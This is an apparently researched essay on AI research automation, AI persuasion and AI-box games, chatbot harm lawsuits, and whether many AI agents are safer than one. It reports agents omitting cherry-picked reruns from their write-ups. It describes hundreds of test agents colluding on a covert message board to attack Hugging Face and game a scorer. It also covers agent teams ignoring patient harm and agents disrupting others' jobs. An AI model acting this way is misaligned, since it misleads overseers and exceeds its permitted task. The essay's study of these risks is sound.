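Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery without a researcher directing them (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent method invented by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen that method, to find a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

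Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and after Epoch allowed for that, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not really help. Both models reran nearly identical training and picked out good results. This can raise the reported score because scores vary by chance. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up at all.

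This is a hard standard because Epoch picked a human project that it already knew had succeeded, and many human projects with the same budget find nothing. But a lack of new ideas was only part of the problem, since newer models did not fully solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra, which did best, reproduced part of the method without acknowledgement. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

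Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering without help, and many of its first ideas resembled the authors'. It then tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong, and dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It spent less than half its budget on each project. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one run ended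 seven hours early.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold probably did not cause them. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may not do as badly.

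These results are compatible with Anthropic's 26 percent. Much of AI research is engineering with a clear measure of success, which agents do well, and a human supervisor can stop a bad experiment on the first day. The agents in both tests had no supervisor. The evidence fits a workforce of models under human direction, broadly as Drexler predicted, much better than it fits a program rewriting itself. Unlike in his account, the workforce consists largely of one company's general models. Claude helps build the next Claude, but this feedback loop depends on a company's staff, budgets and limited supply of chips.

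### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers, have made the strongest case that such surroundings matter more than the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argued that before the economy gains much from a new method, it has to become a reliable product, then people have to learn to use it and organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected a growing share of human work to be directing and checking AI.

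Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply similar reasoning to AI research using Amdahl's law. If AI made half of the work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. That matches METR's estimate for Anthropic, but so would many other combinations of speedup and share of work affected. Gwern drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same law, that owners would cut out the slow human steps. Which will happen depends on whether anything can replace those steps, which the law doesn't determine. The two tests suggest that the agents of mid-2026 could not replace humans in choosing what to research.

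American workplaces fit the essay well. The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily in their work, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that the figures in February were 13, 28 and 50 percent, from a survey of 23,717 employees. Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, almost half of employees rarely or never used AI at work. Where employers had adopted it, 65 percent of staff said it had helped their productivity, but Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* places the benefits mainly in individual tasks, not in how workplaces run. Frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, and most noticed no change in how they worked with colleagues.

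Companies that have gone further are reorganising, though not mainly by dismissing people. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a report in November 2026. According to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, employees had lost jobs to automation at only two. About two-thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, and ten had hired more. At one law firm, junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so the firm had them correct the drafts with senior colleagues. This is the slow adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. However, companies that agree to be interviewed by their supplier are probably not typical.

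As one would expect from the essay, the share of Anthropic employees' agent sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. But agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026 and were six times as many by August. At least one organisation therefore rearranged its work in months, which counts against the essay's limits on speed. An AI company is well placed to do this because its staff understand the product, much of its work produces a score that software can check, and it needs nobody's permission to change how it writes code. These limits are therefore weakest in the AI industry, which determines how fast AI improves.

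The Remote Labor Index is also a problem for the essay. The top score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, while daily use of AI at work rose by only three percentage points in half a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they always distinguished what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it. But factories had to be rebuilt because a motor did only one part of the work. A client who already sends projects to freelancers could send the same brief to an agent without reorganising anything. As agents succeed at more whole projects, more of the economy may be able to adopt them this way.

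## What an AI that can only talk could still do

Most people who use AI still mainly talk to it, and its words can have effects in at least three ways. An AI can persuade people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, give advice that they follow without being able to check it, or supply text that they put to use, such as a program that someone runs. Only persuasion requires the AI to overcome resistance, since someone who asks for advice or code already wants it. These effects matter for proposals to box an AI and proposals to build it as a tool, because both rely partly on the idea that a system limited to words can do little harm if a person has to act on them.

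### Can AI out-argue experts?

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Oxford, AISI, Stanford and the London School of Economics ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further their opinions moved than those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

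| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
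| AI models | Instructions to argue from information | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

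The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. Anyone who boxed an AI could limit how much it writes and how fast, much as Armstrong proposed limiting the information in each answer. This would only partly protect people, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters.

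In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded within months. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Participants from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

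*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, and telling a model to use facts and evidence added more. After being trained specifically to persuade, a model small enough for a laptop did about as well as a version of GPT-4o. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

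### From an opinion to a locked box

Getting a keeper to release an AI is much harder than shifting an opinion by 13 points. The participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds. The money they gave away had come from the researchers minutes earlier. A keeper knows the AI's goal, has instructions to refuse, and may believe that giving in would be a disaster.

An average also may not show how many people changed sides. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Changing sides is closer to what a keeper would have to do, but it is still only a change of opinion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders also may not carry over to a keeper, because dozens of facts can help someone who is undecided about housing policy but are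 less useful to someone whose job is to ignore arguments for release.

The fading of persuasion protects a keeper only if the rules impose a delay. If the keeper can open the box at once, the AI needs to persuade them for only a minute. Save the Children, similarly, kept the donations after the donors' extra generosity had worn off. The follow-up also provides little evidence about a delay of one night, or about a keeper who talks to the same AI every day for a year.

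The experiments weaken one reason for confidence, the belief that nothing could be much more persuasive than a very skilled human. These models already beat the experts at persuasion in text, and the AI-box argument concerns far more capable systems.

### Other people's box games

Several people have repeated Yudkowsky's AI-box game, with mixed results. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* reports that Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI and won many but not all. He approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit.

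A LessWrong member called Tuxedage left a fuller record. He lost a game as the AI in January 2013 and won one that September. After that win, he still wrote in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that gatekeepers should win by default, and he called exceptions a "statistical anomaly". The other win in the title was a game he played as the gatekeeper. He then lost two games as the AI, against people who had outbid others to play him at $300 a game. He later gave his record as three wins and three losses, which seems to include the win as gatekeeper. That would leave two wins in five games as the AI.

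Of the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage in a row, one had given him a 2 percent chance of winning and the other less than 1 percent. Afterwards they thought he would beat an average person 80 or 90 percent of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether they were partly justifying what they had paid. One of them, Alexei, had also changed a rule so that the gatekeeper, instead of the AI, decided the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI said that people were dying while it stayed locked up, Alexei could reply that in this world they weren't.

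In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes letting out the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours. No money was at stake. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes another game, in which the AI player devised a new strategy but lost.

One honest win for the AI would refute the people Yudkowsky was answering, but the games can't show how often persuasion works, because nobody knows how many people have played. Ten wins for the AI would be impressive in 20 games but much less so in 200. Two commenters on Datawitch's account said they had won games as gatekeepers, and one suspected that people don't bother to report wins like these.

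The players were also unusual in that many came from a community that takes dangerous AI seriously. Alexei thought before his game that a real oracle would have a 99 percent chance of beating him. Gatekeepers like that may be more open to losing than people who think the idea is silly.

Secrecy weakens these wins as evidence, as it did Yudkowsky's. A gatekeeper might agree to pretend that he lost, perhaps to make people worry more about AI, and outsiders couldn't tell. Other members read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, which makes simple cheating less likely, but they didn't publish the arguments. One player in Datawitch's game had a reasonable motive for keeping the log private, explaining that they had said many things they wouldn't want posted on LessWrong.

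In one game whose players published most of the log, the person playing the AI won by pleading that confinement was cruel. That plea might work on someone who thinks an AI can suffer, but it might also have worked here because the gatekeeper knew the other player.

Knowing the other player may matter a good deal in these games. Tuxedage advised against playing with friends, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments. The 2025 persuasion study found that tailoring added less than a point, but its models had only a short statement of the person's view and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant that has kept notes on someone for years would know much more.

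SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out, decided after some thought that this had been the wrong choice, but after a real release it would have been too late.

Developers don't keep their models in boxes, but people still decide whether to release them. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that lab staff read a model's output before approving its release, and may be too confident that it can't mislead them. They are better protected than a lone gatekeeper, but they have to decide again for every new model.

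### Advice and code

A keeper who would never let the AI out might still follow harmful advice that nobody can check by reasoning alone, such as the design for Yudkowsky's cancer protein. The persuasion experiments suggest that people have trouble judging even much easier claims.

In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. To keep up with 37 claims in 14 minutes, a participant would have had to check one every 23 seconds. People could look up most political facts later, but many wouldn't, and someone following medical advice may act before checking anything.

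An AI could do all of this without intending to deceive. In the 2025 study, models became less accurate when the researchers pushed them to be more persuasive. An honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie if the user can't tell which answers are wrong.

Code can have effects even if its user never reads it. Suppose a sealed AI writes a program to sort a company's invoices, and an employee copies it onto the company's network and runs it. The AI is still sealed, but the program can now open any file the employee can. Karnofsky's tool displays an answer instead of carrying it out, but if the answer is code, the user may need only one click to run it. Even when the AI is isolated, the employee's best protection is to test the program first, like any unfamiliar program, somewhere with no access to anything valuable.

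An AI's words can also reach people who never chose to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The campaign chooses the voters and supplies their phone numbers, so the model only has to write. A small charity could use the same ability to compete with richer ones. But a company that owns a leading model could decide which causes the model will argue for, and this would give the company influence even if everyone had equal access.

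### The states' suits against OpenAI

An AI might also harm the person it is talking to without trying to change that person's mind. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave harmful medical advice and encouraged users to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Florida had made similar allegations in June.

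In *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, McLaughlin (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading, age-specific protections". The company said that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. It also said that 90 percent of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or getting work done.

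The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and ChatGPT's role in each case will be hard to establish. It has more than a billion users, so some would come to harm while using it even if it had no effect on them. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already written to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that their letter referred to at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part. Six cases can't show how common such harm is, but the allegations describe a plausible way for it to happen.

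This is almost the reverse of the AI-box story, in which an AI with a plan wears down a keeper who has orders to resist. According to the states, ChatGPT went along with what vulnerable people already believed or feared, and the user might be a teenager whom nobody had warned. A model with no goals could do this if its developer trained it to give answers people like.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the suits cover OpenAI's collection of children's data and refer to cybersecurity incidents, as well as harm from conversations. But cutting ChatGPT off from the internet would do little to prevent the delusions and self-harm the states describe. The safeguards OpenAI lists limit how long people talk to ChatGPT and what it says to them, and let parents set restrictions.

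## Whether many agents are safer than one

Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will never mislead its users or overstep its instructions. Some researchers would therefore divide important work among several AI systems, so that the systems can check one another's work. This could fail if the systems cooperate against the people they work for, or if they all make the same mistake.

### Drexler's case that AI systems need not collude

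Around 1990, Drexler told the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that he thought people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they didn't trust by having the systems check one another. Minsky urged him to publish the idea. Drexler eventually published it in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute and later adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

The usual objection was that very intelligent systems would agree among themselves to deceive us. Drexler answered that their ability to do so depends on conditions that developers largely control.

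| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
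| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Suppose a laboratory wants a new drug. Several AI systems propose molecules, and several others are rewarded for finding dangers in them. Each system sees only what its job requires, cannot message the others and starts afresh with every question. To hide a danger, a system would need every critic to stay silent about it, and it would have no way to arrange that. Drexler thought developers would want most of these features anyway, because competition and criticism produce better answers.

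The argument holds only if the critics really differ. If each of 20 critics has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet about a deception, and they decide independently, all 20 will keep quiet only about 12 percent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all 20 will keep quiet 90 percent of the time.

Critics of the scheme reply that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume they won't find a way. They may not even need to communicate, since each could predict how the others reason, then cooperate if they seemed likely to do the same. People couldn't take part because they couldn't predict the systems well enough. Critics also worry that a system good at critiquing other systems has to reason skilfully about deception, which developers might prefer a powerful system never to learn.

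The reply shows that collusion is possible, but not that it is inevitable. It also assumes that the systems have lasting aims to bargain over, and a system that judges one answer and then stops may have none. The objection is most convincing for two or three similar systems with vastly superhuman ability and few restrictions. For today's models, a more immediate problem is that they may fail together without colluding.

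### How alike are their mistakes?

Reviewers may share only some of their blind spots. Suppose two of them each miss 10 percent of the faults in a program. If *p* is the share that each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both will miss a share of

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faults will both miss 1 percent if their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 10 percent if their misses are identical (*ρ* = 1). At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5 percent, so adding the second reviewer cuts missed faults by 45 percent, compared with 90 percent if the misses were independent.

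Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI "judges", which decide which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the researchers' measure, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

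Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it, and this will be counted as a shared error. Because the judges are wrong so rarely, even a few mistakes in the key would raise the correlation a good deal.

Other tests, however, also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

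Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had said the models were related.

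Correlations between pairs of reviewers can also understate the risk that all of them miss the same fault. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all faults, and no two reviewers' misses are correlated. The share of faults that all three miss can be anywhere from zero to a quarter, depending on how their misses overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

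#### Making reviewers more different

Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, only 0.07, between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but by these figures a leading model and a small one used as judges would both be wrong on roughly 4 percent of questions, compared with roughly 5 percent for two leading models. However, the small model would raise false alarms, because it would often object when the leading model was right.

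Variety can help with programming too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It warns that different vendors' models may share training data, so developers should measure how independent the models are, and do so again after every update. Reviewers who only check the program against its specification will not find faults in the specification, however many reviewers there are.

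Developers can also give copies of one model different information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests between services. When all nine received the same random number with their instructions, they tended to make similar choices and left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number reduced the waste. This worked because the agents only had to choose differently. It would not help with a task that required knowledge they all lacked.

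### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another.

To test its models' cybersecurity skills, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to break into by the required method. On 8 July an agent with one of these impossible tasks found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 had used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

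The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed a program would check their transcripts and reject any answers obtained by forbidden methods. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI had no such program running, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. The AI found that most had more than one motive. 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to help the others, and some pressed reluctant agents to do the same. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR describes one that called it malicious and stayed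 out.

#### One system or many?

About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

But each agent had its own task, budget and working memory, so they had to organise themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents made rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, and some later began signing messages after one accidentally impersonated another. They also interfered with each other's work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. By Kokotajlo's tests of unity, they had much the same values but not the same memories. I would call them an organisation staffed mostly by copies, less unified than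 one mind but much more so than 700 strangers.

Most of the conditions in Drexler's table favoured collusion. The agents were similar, could write to one another freely and could watch what the others did over several days. The attack didn't need every agent, so one refusal couldn't stop it. Only the number of agents should have made collusion harder, and here it meant that more of them could work on the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents apart, so the incident shows that a developer can wrongly believe one of Drexler's conditions holds. It doesn't test his design, which would have had critics with opposing aims and limited communication channels.

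METR's investigation was also not fully independent. The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to say plainly that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

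### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents can also do harm in a team that is working as its owner intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to teams, using five Claude models. In the programming jobs, a team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager gave each programmer one part of the work.

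One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

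With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only one to five points for the two weakest models. In a second job, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, and most of the popular articles were false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

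Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers kept to their own part, so teams less often ran the finished program on real data. When teams found that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. The average gap across the five models was 24 points, but it shrank to about four once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news job.

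Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager document what safety required of the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis job. In the news job, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored eight points lower. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead, worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals.

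This complicates Drexler's argument, because separate roles caused much of the trouble when none of them covered the finished program. It also supports his argument, because the remedy was another separate role, the lead. But the team's safety then depends heavily on the lead's judgement. If the lead is a copy of the programmers, it can correct their neglect but may share their blind spots.

#### An agent for each person

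The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each person has their own agent and all the agents draw on one limited resource. It compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best possible outcome.

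| What people shared | One agent for everyone | An agent each | With the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 users | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for releasing code | 92% | 81% | 97% | A lead agent, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last item |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on what other callers report |

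In the fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's request about twice as often as a team did. Some requests affected safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In teams, another user's agent often placed the order before it had read the message about the request. The researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5, and 46 percent succeeded with nothing changed, compared with 73 percent when software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages.

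Larger groups did worse at sharing a computing budget, partly because most agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank others' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a group can do better even when some of its members are treated unfairly.

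Drexler recommended limiting communication to make collusion harder, but this can also prevent useful cooperation. The Opus 5 agents sharing a computing budget achieved only 7 percent of the best outcome when they couldn't exchange messages. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't talk did better than those that could, probably because shared patient notes already gave them much of what they needed. A few well-designed channels may therefore be both safer and more useful than an open message board.

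Most of these failures were bad service rather than disasters, and the remedies worked well. A single agent may also be unacceptable because rival companies won't give one agent all their secrets. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents with different owners meet, nobody may be in a position to appoint a lead. A patchwork AGI would have the same problem.

### Harm without a culprit

In *Box inversion revisited* (2023), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposed that many problems people had studied for a single powerful AI have counterparts in a world of many AI systems. He inverted the old picture of an AI inside a boundary that may push its way out, so that people are inside the boundary and AI systems all around them push in.

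Someone's news, job offers, loans and messages might all pass through AI systems with different owners. No single system would control that person's life, but together they would determine much of what the person sees and can do. Shutting one down would change little, so the practical task is to protect the person's privacy, attention and ability to refuse. Comparing a single AI with many agents raises useful questions, but it doesn't prove that every problem in one case has a match in the other.

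Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made a more detailed argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

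The changes could reinforce one another. If companies replace workers with AI, a government that got most of its revenue from taxes on wages comes to depend on taxing those companies, which can use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them. Voters can still object, but they may get their information from AI systems that the same companies run. All of this can happen without any AI disobeying its owner, and each decision may look sensible to the person who makes it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making every AI do what its developer intends would not be enough.

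The main reply is that people would have AI on their side too. If their assistants were capable and loyal, they could warn people about losing influence, explain which policies would help and represent them in negotiations. People would start with the vote, the law and most property, so they could act before losing power.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but noticing may not be enough to prevent it. A company that keeps its human staff while its rivals automate may go bankrupt, however good the advice it gets, and a country may similarly fear falling behind. People have sometimes solved such problems with rules that bind everyone at once, such as limits on pollution and child labour. Doing so again would require governments that are still accountable to their people, and according to the argument, AI would weaken that accountability.
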